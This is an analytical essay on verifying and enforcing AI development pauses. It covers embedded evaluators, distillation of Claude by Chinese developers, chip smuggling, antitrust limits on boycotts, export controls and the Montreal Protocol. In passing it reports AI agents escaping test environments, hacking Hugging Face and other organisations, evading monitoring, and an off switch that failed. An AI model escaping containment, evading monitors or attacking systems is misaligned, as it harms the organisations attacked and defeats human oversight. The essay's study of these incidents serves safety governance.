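| Staff transfer | Capabilities work by more than 100 people | The work of their remaining colleagues | Evaluators, by talking to staff |

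The costs are hard to estimate from outside. The release hold could reduce sales if a competitor launches something better in the meantime. The staff transfer looks expensive because people who can train frontier models are scarce. The delay may cost less than it appears to, since Anthropic can use the chips for other work until January.

In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) posted the key passage of Amodei's announcement to LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One commenter, Archimedes, asked whether anybody could tell if the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be spending the next six weeks on their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another, Jacob Young, replied that faking such a public pause would be egregious and that somebody would probably blow the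 whistle.

Young's answer is fairly persuasive that Amodei did not lie outright. A lie would also have been risky, because Anthropic had just become a listed company and the law punishes false statements to investors. Young's answer is less persuasive against the possibility that Archimedes raised, because everything Amodei said could be true even if the schedule had a convenient gap. To rule that out, somebody would have to see Anthropic's earlier plans for the run.

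### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators working inside the company are the obvious people to ask. Outside testers used to see mainly finished models, shortly before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testing at that stage couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that some risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. A tester who receives only the model can't examine those procedures.

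Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US regulator, keeps examiners at the largest national banks year-round. They read internal records and question staff, and if they find unsafe practices, the agency can order changes or impose fines. The bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't send them away. Most of the examiners' findings stay confidential. AI evaluators, by contrast, can publish much of what they find but can't order anything.

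Supervisors can fail even when they have legal powers. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough.

Anthropic began first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Six METR staff have workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it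 can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations with narrower assignments:

| Evaluator | Assignment at OpenAI | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations |
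| METR | Searching OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed | Its findings, with redactions |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site, checking whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Its view of the tests' scope and quality |
| Goodfire | Analysing models' internal calculations to monitor and debug training | Some lessons, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

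Evaluators who handle sensitive material must work in OpenAI's offices on its computers, and a committee of the board can read their reports without redactions, according to 金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms Apollo accepted. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

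The rule about conversations is a real restriction, because staff often know about problems that are never written down, though it also protects OpenAI from having one engineer's guess published as fact. The right to report a refusal makes up for some of the loss, since readers can draw their own conclusions if a company keeps declining to confirm things. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

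Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had offered. Mowshowitz agrees, though he praises the choice of evaluators. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord is much easier to fulfil than the pledge because it asks only for an outside auditor.

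Gyges (2026) thinks in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that even full access would achieve little. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few people and that any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows.

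Gyges is right about authority, but a small team without power can still be useful, as METR and Redwood showed when they found a way that OpenAI's agents could avoid monitoring. METR and Redwood's ties to the companies are more worrying for close judgments, such as whether AI research has sped up by a factor of 1.9 or 2.1, than for a software flaw that anyone can reproduce.

To verify a slowdown, evaluators would need to track the pace of development. OpenAI's four evaluators are focusing on alignment and safeguards. METR's staff at Anthropic have wider access and could probably tell whether a large pretraining run had started before January. If METR published even one sentence on this, it would remove most of the doubt about Anthropic's delay.

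### Why six weeks might be worth two or three days

In the AI Futures Project's reaction to the essay, Lifland reports that Anthropic's training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this is slightly too low.

The figure is so small because Anthropic's researchers and existing models will keep finding improvements through December, which the January run can use. The project models AI development as a feedback loop, in which better models speed up the research that leads to still better ones. The company therefore loses only the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers during the six-week delay.

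A much simpler calculation than the project's shows how this works. Suppose the new model would make research 1 + b times as fast as it is with the old ones, and the company delays it by d days. The company then reaches any later milestone

d × b ÷ (1 + b)

days late. With a delay of 42 days and a new model that speeds up research by 6% (b = 0.06), the result is about 2.4 days, which is in the project's range. If the new model would speed up research by 50%, the result is 14 days. So the estimate depends heavily on how much one new pretraining run adds to what Anthropic can already do by improving its existing models. If AI is taking over research as quickly as Amodei believes, the larger figure is at least conceivable.

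Lifland expects more from Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company keeps it up, than from the six-week delay, because the wait recurs with each major model and directly restricts the use of new models to build their successors.

OpenAI may similarly have lost more progress from its 11-day halt in September than Anthropic will lose from its six weeks. The halt stopped all training and tool use for the most capable models, so much less of the research could continue. OpenAI presumably lost less than 11 days of progress, because staff could still write code, plan experiments and use weaker models.

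Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and roughly an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one.

These two assessments are hard to reconcile. If Anthropic keeps improving its models during the delay and loses only two or three days of progress, it also loses only two or three days of its lead. If it gives up six weeks of its lead, it must be holding back its own capabilities by about six weeks.

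They fit together better if Amodei is thinking about products. Anthropic's next model may reach customers six weeks later, and a competitor could meanwhile win contracts that are hard to win back. But Anthropic's research could have almost caught up by the time any company builds dangerous AI. In that case, the delay is a commercial sacrifice but gives the world very little extra time.

Competition further reduces the benefit of a pause. If another developer is one month behind Anthropic and doesn't slow down, it will reach dangerous capabilities at most a month after Anthropic would have, however long Anthropic pauses.

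The estimate of two to three days measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive and leaves out the safety work done during the delay. Six weeks of better security could be worth much more if it prevents a thief from copying the next model, and a hundred extra people working on safety may matter more than the timing. Those benefits don't depend on anyone else slowing down, so they are a better reason for a company to act alone.

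### Whether rivals followed

In August, a few days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it didn't need a pause for its own most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had warned in June about models that improve themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that neither company was actually stopping and that both were preparing to sell shares.

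Anthropic's position was consistent with its policy, since in February it had dropped its general promise to pause. Like OpenAI, though, Anthropic had a containment problem. TechSpot reported that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked three organisations. A company that slows down alone after such a failure gives the others time to overtake it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in early September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

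In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) asked whether anyone else would do the same. No major rival appears to have announced a matching delay in the first few days, but that is too short a time to conclude much.

Competitors have been more willing to copy Anthropic's use of evaluators. OpenAI had a limited version in place a month after Anthropic's began. This resembles what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice puts pressure on the rest. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies usually become much more interested in that practice afterward.

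Rivals could plausibly follow Anthropic's example, but this probably works best for practices that require little of them, such as giving evaluators desks and some staff time. A rival that copied a training delay would give up part of its position in the race, while one that ignored the delay would gain on Anthropic. Mowshowitz objects more fundamentally that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set the example, which pushes its rivals to race as well.

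### A delay as a signal

A delay could still be useful if it persuaded other developers or governments that a company would keep a future agreement. To do that, it has to be a delay that a company planning to cheat wouldn't accept. If Lifland's estimate is right, postponing a pretraining run doesn't meet this condition, because a company could give up two or three days of progress, win its rivals' trust and then race ahead. OpenAI's halts are also weak evidence that it would keep an agreement, because after a model had escaped, even a company with no interest in a joint slowdown would have wanted to fix its containment before continuing.

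Anthropic's 14-day wait is more promising. It is a bigger sacrifice and it recurs, so a company that was only pretending would have to keep making it. If METR confirmed each wait, competitors would gradually build up a record to judge Anthropic by. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and can end it at any time.

The pauses may be more useful as practice for an international agreement. OpenAI's September halt had a clear trigger, a defined scope and stated conditions for resuming, and it revealed that an off switch didn't work. Negotiators could reuse most of these terms, but someone other than OpenAI would have to judge whether the company had met the conditions.

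Company pauses are least likely to persuade China. The national research pause that Lifland wants as a signal to Beijing goes far beyond anything a company has done. A Chinese official may not see Anthropic's delay as a concession, because one of its main purposes is to protect the model's weights, presumably from Chinese state hackers among others. The official would also have no way to verify the delay, and would be negotiating with an American government that hadn't ordered it and couldn't promise that it would last.

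## Cutting off a rival: models, chips, antitrust law and force

A company that holds back while a competitor pushes ahead can refuse to sell that competitor AI services, and suppliers can refuse to sell the competitor chips or rent it computing power. Anthropic and Nvidia have both cut off customers since 2025. Neither did so to enforce a pause, but these cases give some idea of how much a private penalty would hurt a defector, meaning a developer that breaks an agreement, or stays outside it, while others hold back.

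### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies could still buy access through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published that September, barred any organisation more than 50% owned by companies based in China or another unsupported region, wherever the organisation operated. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve their own models. The ban could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025).

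Anthropic was worried about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can do it too if it can ask the stronger model enough questions.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 10 June, Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee that operators linked to Alibaba had used around 25,000 fake accounts to collect another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, named seven Chinese developers and reported much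 higher counts for most of the developers it measured.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
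| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |

SenseTime, the seventh, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

These figures all come from Anthropic, which wants stricter export controls and has cited the copying as a reason for them. The three developers accused in February had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. But Just Security notes that OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts on their own models, so the general pattern seems believable even if some of the counts are wrong. Better detection could also explain part of the increase.

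### How far the refusal worked

Chinese developers still used Claude despite the ban, through proxy services that open accounts under false identities and resell access. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

Anthropic refused to serve Moonshot, but Moonshot apparently resold Claude's answers anyway. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them the answers as if its Kimi model had written them. It relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days.

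Refusing access worked better when Anthropic refused nearly everyone. It had seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public couldn't use. Claude also now summarises its reasoning before it answers, which makes the records less useful for training another model. When Zhipu tried to extract the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, the safeguards spoiled enough of the results that Zhipu gave up. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker.

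Zhipu's switch shows why one company's refusal does little. The customer switches to another supplier, and the company that refused loses the revenue. To hurt a defector, all the leading developers would have to refuse together, which raises the antitrust problem discussed below.

Even a joint refusal might not matter much to the developers a pause mainly concerns. Losing access to Claude would inconvenience OpenAI or Google, but each has its own frontier model. It would hurt a follower more, because copying helps a follower catch up with a leader that has paused.

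Anthropic's ban also differs from a penalty because it applies to every Chinese-controlled company, whatever that company does. If Moonshot stopped training new models and invited inspectors in, it still couldn't buy Claude. The ban may protect Anthropic's technology, but it gives Moonshot no reason to slow down.

### Chips and computing power

Suppliers of computing power could hurt a defector more than a rival developer could. Nvidia could stop selling it chips and withdraw technical support. A cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google could close the defector's account, which would stop work on the rented chips almost at once.

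How much a developer would lose by being cut off from computing power depends on who owns the chips. Google and Meta run their own data centres, so no provider can cut them off. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, sometimes from competitors. In 2026 Anthropic announced a computing deal with SpaceX, the owner of xAI. If SpaceX believed Anthropic was breaking a pause, it could threaten Anthropic with a serious loss by suspending service, but Anthropic has no comparable hold over SpaceX. A provider that suspended service would breach its contract unless the contract allowed suspension for that reason. Developers that want a slowdown could add such a clause to their next contracts.

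A chip boycott works much more slowly, because it doesn't affect the chips a defector already has. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer expects its computing power to double every year, and all its suppliers cut it off. After t years it has a share

(1 ÷ 2)ᵗ

of the computing power it had planned. That is 84% after three months and 50% after a year. A developer that needed only one more large training run could finish it before the boycott made much difference.

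Suppliers also have little reason to start a boycott. A developer that is racing while others pause should be willing to pay more than usual for chips. If Nvidia refused to sell to that developer, it would lose the revenue and might push the developer towards another chip designer, while everyone would share the benefits of a safer world.

### What Huang told the Senate

Testimony by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gives some evidence of how well a supplier polices its customers. Nvidia had long denied that its best chips were reaching China in violation of US export controls. But on 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules and could not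 control how its chips moved through the supply chain.

Most of the details concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia tried to check the shipments itself, but the chips usually arrive inside computers that can sit in boxes for weeks or months. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes Huang as saying that Nvidia "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025.

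Huang said Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department is investigating. But even on Huang's account, Nvidia couldn't make a customer open its boxes, and its only sanction was to stop selling, by which time Megaspeed already had the chips. Huang also said Nvidia was learning from media reports about affiliates that Megaspeed may have worked with. He attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer", a buyer too far down the chain for a no-sale list to reach.

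Some of this was presumably deliberate. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting profits at the expense of national security, and a company that sells billions of dollars of chips to one customer has an obvious reason not to examine that customer closely. Huang had also signed the White House Accord in September, but its promises concern model safety, not chip tracing.

Developers can also use chips they don't possess. In his opening statement, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). To stop this, cloud providers would have to know who their customers really are, and Anthropic's trouble with fake accounts suggests this is difficult.

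Export controls are laws with criminal penalties, so the smuggling is a failure of state enforcement as well as Nvidia's. The state can try to fix this with new laws, and Congress is considering two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, that would add controls on chip exports. But Nvidia can't give itself the power to search a warehouse in Singapore, and its competitors might sell to anyone it turned away.

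### The dress designers' boycott

If one company's refusal is too weak, others could join it, but they would risk breaking American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints, but they treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", so defendants can't argue that theirs was reasonable.

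The facts of *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1941, are uncomfortably close to what AI developers would need to do. The Guild's members made women's dresses and the fabrics for them. Other manufacturers copied their designs and sold the copies for less, which was generally legal because neither patents nor copyright protected the designs. So the members agreed not to sell to any shop that stocked copies. They had more than 60% of the market for dresses that wholesaled at $10.75 or more, and over 12,000 retailers signed up to cooperate.

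The Guild did all four jobs that enforcement requires. It registered designs and set the rules. It sent shoppers into stores to look for copies and audited its members' books. It ran tribunals, with a right of appeal, to decide whether a dress was a copy. Shops that refused to cooperate lost their supplies, and members who sold to those shops paid heavy fines. This system was much more complete than any that AI companies have proposed to run themselves.

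The Court upheld the FTC's order to stop the boycott. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the Guild was "an extra-governmental agency" that made rules for commerce and punished violations outside the courts. He saw the Guild's good organisation as part of the problem, because the Guild was taking over a job that belonged to Congress. The Court added that the boycott would have been illegal even if every state's law had treated copying as a wrong. The Guild's members should have sued the copiers rather than punishing them.

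### Applying it to a pause

Suppose that five American developers agree to pause and one of them secretly resumes training. The other four agree to stop selling it AI services, and they persuade cloud companies and Nvidia to cut it off too. If the defector sued, a court would work through roughly these questions:

1. Was there an agreement? Section 1 covers only joint action. Since *United States v. Colgate* (1919), a company has generally been free to choose its own customers, so Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies raises no problem under this rule. The four developers did agree. They couldn't safely avoid the problem by acting in parallel after hinting at it in public, because courts sometimes infer an agreement from such behaviour.
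2. Did the agreement restrain trade? The boycott is meant to stop a competitor from getting what it needs to compete, so this is easy to show. The pause itself is also a restraint, since competitors who agree to delay better products are limiting what they sell.
3. Is it illegal per se? Under the 1941 decision it probably would be. The newer cases described below leave more room for argument.
4. If not, does it have a good enough justification? The developers would say that they were preventing a catastrophe. This defence is weaker in court than it sounds.
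5. What do the developers owe? A successful private plaintiff recovers three times its loss, and any one of the defendants can be liable for the whole amount. The government can also prosecute. The maximum criminal penalty is normally $100 million for a company and ten years in prison for an individual.

The damages could leave an offender better off than if its rivals had not retaliated. In the earlier example, retaliation cost the offender $1 billion, too little to outweigh the $5 billion it gained by breaking the pause. If that retaliation had been an illegal boycott, the four rivals could owe the offender $3 billion, which is more than the retaliation cost it.

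### How later cases softened the rule

In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, or illegal per se. It said a boycott is more likely to be illegal per se if the companies involved have market power or control something a competitor needs. A year later, in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists*, the Court ruled against dentists who had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers, but only after examining the agreement's actual effects.

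These cases would help a group of small AI companies that expelled a rule-breaker from a shared testing programme. They help much less with the boycott imagined above, because the leading developers, the main cloud companies and Nvidia control things that a competitor needs. Courts still condemn boycotts most readily when companies persuade suppliers to cut off a competitor.

Even if a court agreed to weigh the reasons for cutting off a rival, it might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court replied that it could consider only whether an agreement helped or harmed competition, and that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. An argument that competition between AI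 developers is dangerous looks very much like the argument the Court rejected.

Under antitrust law, developers could defend a safety standard more easily than an agreement to improve models more slowly. If they agreed on a test for whether a model can escape from a sandbox, they could argue that it makes AI products more trustworthy and helps customers compare them. An agreement to slow down has no such benefit for customers. Courts are usually sympathetic to safety standards of this kind if the procedure is fair and competitors can't use the standards to exclude each other.

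Nobody has tested these arguments on an AI pause, and a judge who believed the threat of catastrophe was real might find a way to distinguish the old cases. But a company's lawyers have to advise it before it joins a boycott, and they would probably tell it not to join.

### Routes that need government approval

Companies can lawfully ask the government for a pause together, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act doesn't prohibit joint lobbying. That protects the July petition and the companies' calls for legislation. To coordinate a slowdown directly, they would need more:

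- Congress could pass an exemption. This is the safest route, and it could specify the penalties that companies may impose on a defector.
- The Justice Department could issue a business review letter, which explains whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter doesn't stop a defector from suing.
- The president could approve a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. The companies would then have a defence against antitrust claims for what they did under the agreement.

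Section 708 looks the most practical because it already exists. The government has to find that there is a threat to national defence, and the attorney general has to conclude that no approach less harmful to competition would work. Officials supervise the meetings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic.

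But officials have mostly used such agreements to increase or share out supply, and a slowdown would restrict it. The agreement would also be voluntary, so a developer could decline to join. It could make a boycott of that developer lawful if the approved plan provided for one, but the administration would have to want this, and one that treats AI as a contest with China may not.

Amodei and Altman disagree about how much depends on such approval. Amodei thinks some coordination between developers needs government support, at least in the form of a narrow exemption, while Altman thinks safety work need not wait for one. Both seem partly right. OpenAI has already taken safety measures of its own without an exemption, but it can't agree with Anthropic and Google on how fast all three will improve their models without legal risk, and agreeing on how to punish xAI for going faster would be riskier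 still. Altman's point is a good answer to a company that uses antitrust law as an excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't provide a way to enforce a joint pause.

### Why a company can't use force

MIRI's draft treaty would allow states to sabotage a dangerous AI project by cyberattack if milder measures fail. AI companies increasingly have the technical means to do this too, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face, but the law stops them.

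The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to break into somebody else's computer or to damage it deliberately with malicious code. Intentional damage can carry up to ten years in prison for a first offence, and the victim can also sue. The act has no exception for a company that attacks because its rival broke a promise, or even because the rival attacked first. It also covers many computers abroad, so a cyberattack on a Chinese laboratory would be a crime in the United States. The Chinese government might also reasonably mistake the attack for an act of the US government.

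The same act exempts lawfully authorised work by American police and intelligence agencies. So the US government could in some circumstances disable a training run it considered a threat, but a developer that did the same would be committing a felony.

A company may still defend its own systems. Anthropic can block an account, or change what Claude reveals so that a model trained on its outputs learns less, because both happen on Anthropic's own servers. It can't follow the traffic back to a competitor and delete the model that the competitor trained on those outputs.

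This limit seems right. If developers could attack each other whenever they suspected a violation, each would have to prepare for attacks by the others, and a company that was losing the race could falsely claim a violation.

### What one government letter did in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to them, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

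On 26 June the government exempted some trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign employees, from the restriction on Mythos 5. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

No private refusal has had nearly as much effect. Anthropic has spent more than a year trying to keep certain customers away from Claude, and they keep coming back under other names. The Commerce Department made two models unavailable worldwide with one letter, because Anthropic's managers had to obey it. Breaking export-control law can mean up to 20 years in prison. The department also didn't have to persuade Google or OpenAI to join in.

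The threat also influenced companies that hadn't received a letter. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, then released it widely after officials approved in July. Adam Conner describes this in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. The law firm Spencer Fane concludes in *Ceasefire, not peace treaty* that directives backed by criminal penalties made the "voluntary" framework coercive in practice.

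A private company seems to have started all this. Mayer Brown cites reports that an American company told senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards that gave access to their hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the report apparently came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest backers. The strongest penalty a company can help impose on another may therefore come from reporting it to the government. Such reports are also easy to abuse, since a company could report a competitor's flaw and keep quiet about the same flaw in its own model. According to Spencer Fane, other models could reproduce the problem that got Mythos and Fable withdrawn.

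### Power without clear rules

The order's legal basis was weak. The Commerce Department relied on its authority over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and had said in three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014 that remote use of software isn't an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also describes the export rules as a strained fit. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

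Even if the order was lawful, it would be poorly suited to enforcing a pause. It controlled who could use two finished models but did not restrict training the next one. Anthropic's American staff could presumably have kept using Mythos to build its successor. A government that wanted to stop a training run would need a different power, such as the one Amodei later asked Congress to create.

Nobody had told Anthropic in advance what would trigger the order, either. Transformer called the decision arbitrary because it wasn't based on a formal test or agreed threshold, and said it was hard to tell whether the motive was safety or dislike of the company. There was some reason for doubt, because the Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. Lawfare reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, while the government had no plans to treat models with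 similar abilities the same way.

The government has since finished its framework for releasing frontier models but hasn't published it. Conner's October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), lists what remains unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. Whether they may share models matters for an international agreement because foreign inspectors would need access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that Washington's volatility undercuts global safety and governance.

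The letter could not have affected Alibaba or DeepSeek. The US government can restrict their access to chips and punish companies that help them, but only the Chinese government can order them to switch off a model. Under a treaty, each government would be responsible for giving such orders to its own developers. The US government has shown that it can do this within a day, but not yet that it would do so under a published rule against a company it favors.

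## How chemical companies' support for rules worked with and without enforcement

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the largest maker of those chemicals supported it. Two years later, American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care, a voluntary safety programme that had no real penalties for its first decade. Many of the same companies took part in both, so comparing them gives some idea of how much difference enforcement makes when companies already support the rules.

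### Why DuPont changed its mind

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In the mid-1970s the American company DuPont owned more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation.

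DuPont promised to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. In the meantime, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), it helped pay for research, asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results, and warned that industries connected to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. DuPont would decide for itself when the research was credible enough, much as AI developers decide whether a model has crossed one of their own thresholds.

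The United States restricted CFCs in aerosols after consumer companies had begun to drop them. European governments didn't follow, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. AI developers fear a similar loss when they say they can't stop alone. DuPont later supported the Montreal Protocol only after US officials could assure it that the treaty wouldn't give European producers an advantage.

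Pressure to regulate CFCs eased in the early 1980s. New scientific reports predicted much less ozone loss, the Reagan administration had little interest in regulation, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. Its chemists had already identified several, but customers wouldn't pay more for them while CFCs were legal.

In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two DuPont scientists reviewed the evidence the next year and concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. One of them and the head of the industry's lobby group also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. In September 1986, DuPont publicly supported an international limit.

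It had a commercial reason as well. Ordinary CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, and DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much. If a company keeps a share r of its old sales volume and charges k times the old price, its revenue changes by a factor of

k × r.

At five times the price, DuPont could sell 80% less and still bring in the same revenue. It hoped that one family of substitutes would meet as much as 40% of future demand. If it had kept 40% of its own volume at that price, its revenue would have doubled, though its profits would have risen by less because the substitutes were harder to make. None of this could happen until governments took the cheaper product off the market.

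In September 1987 governments signed a treaty that required industrialised countries to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont still denied that an immediate cut was necessary. It preferred the treaty to a purely American law partly because the law would probably have been stricter. In March 1988 a scientific panel that included a DuPont scientist reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

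DuPont's chairman said the company had simply acted on the evidence. Maxwell and Briscoe think its 1986 change of strategy had largely settled the matter and the new findings brought the date forward. They also report that a DuPont vice-president wanted to make the announcement before a competitor could take the credit. These explanations are compatible, and a government that can write the promise into law doesn't need to know which is right. But it did need the law, since Smith (1998) notes that DuPont went on making CFCs in both richer and poorer countries between 1988 and 1995, while it introduced the substitutes.

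### What the treaty could do that DuPont couldn't

Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 text only a partial solution. Governments strengthened it several times, and in London in 1990 they agreed to end all CFC production by 2000. By then the treaty had three tools that no company could have supplied.

The first was a set of trade restrictions against countries that stayed out. Members stopped buying CFCs from them, later stopped selling to them, and also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Suppose a country gains G by staying outside and loses trade worth L with each of the n trading partners that have joined. It does better to join when

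n × L > G.

Suppose a country would gain $300 million by staying out of the treaty but lose $20 million for each trading partner that joined (both figures are invented). It should join once more than 15 of its partners have. Each new member makes it more expensive for the rest to stay out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, although trade was not the only reason.

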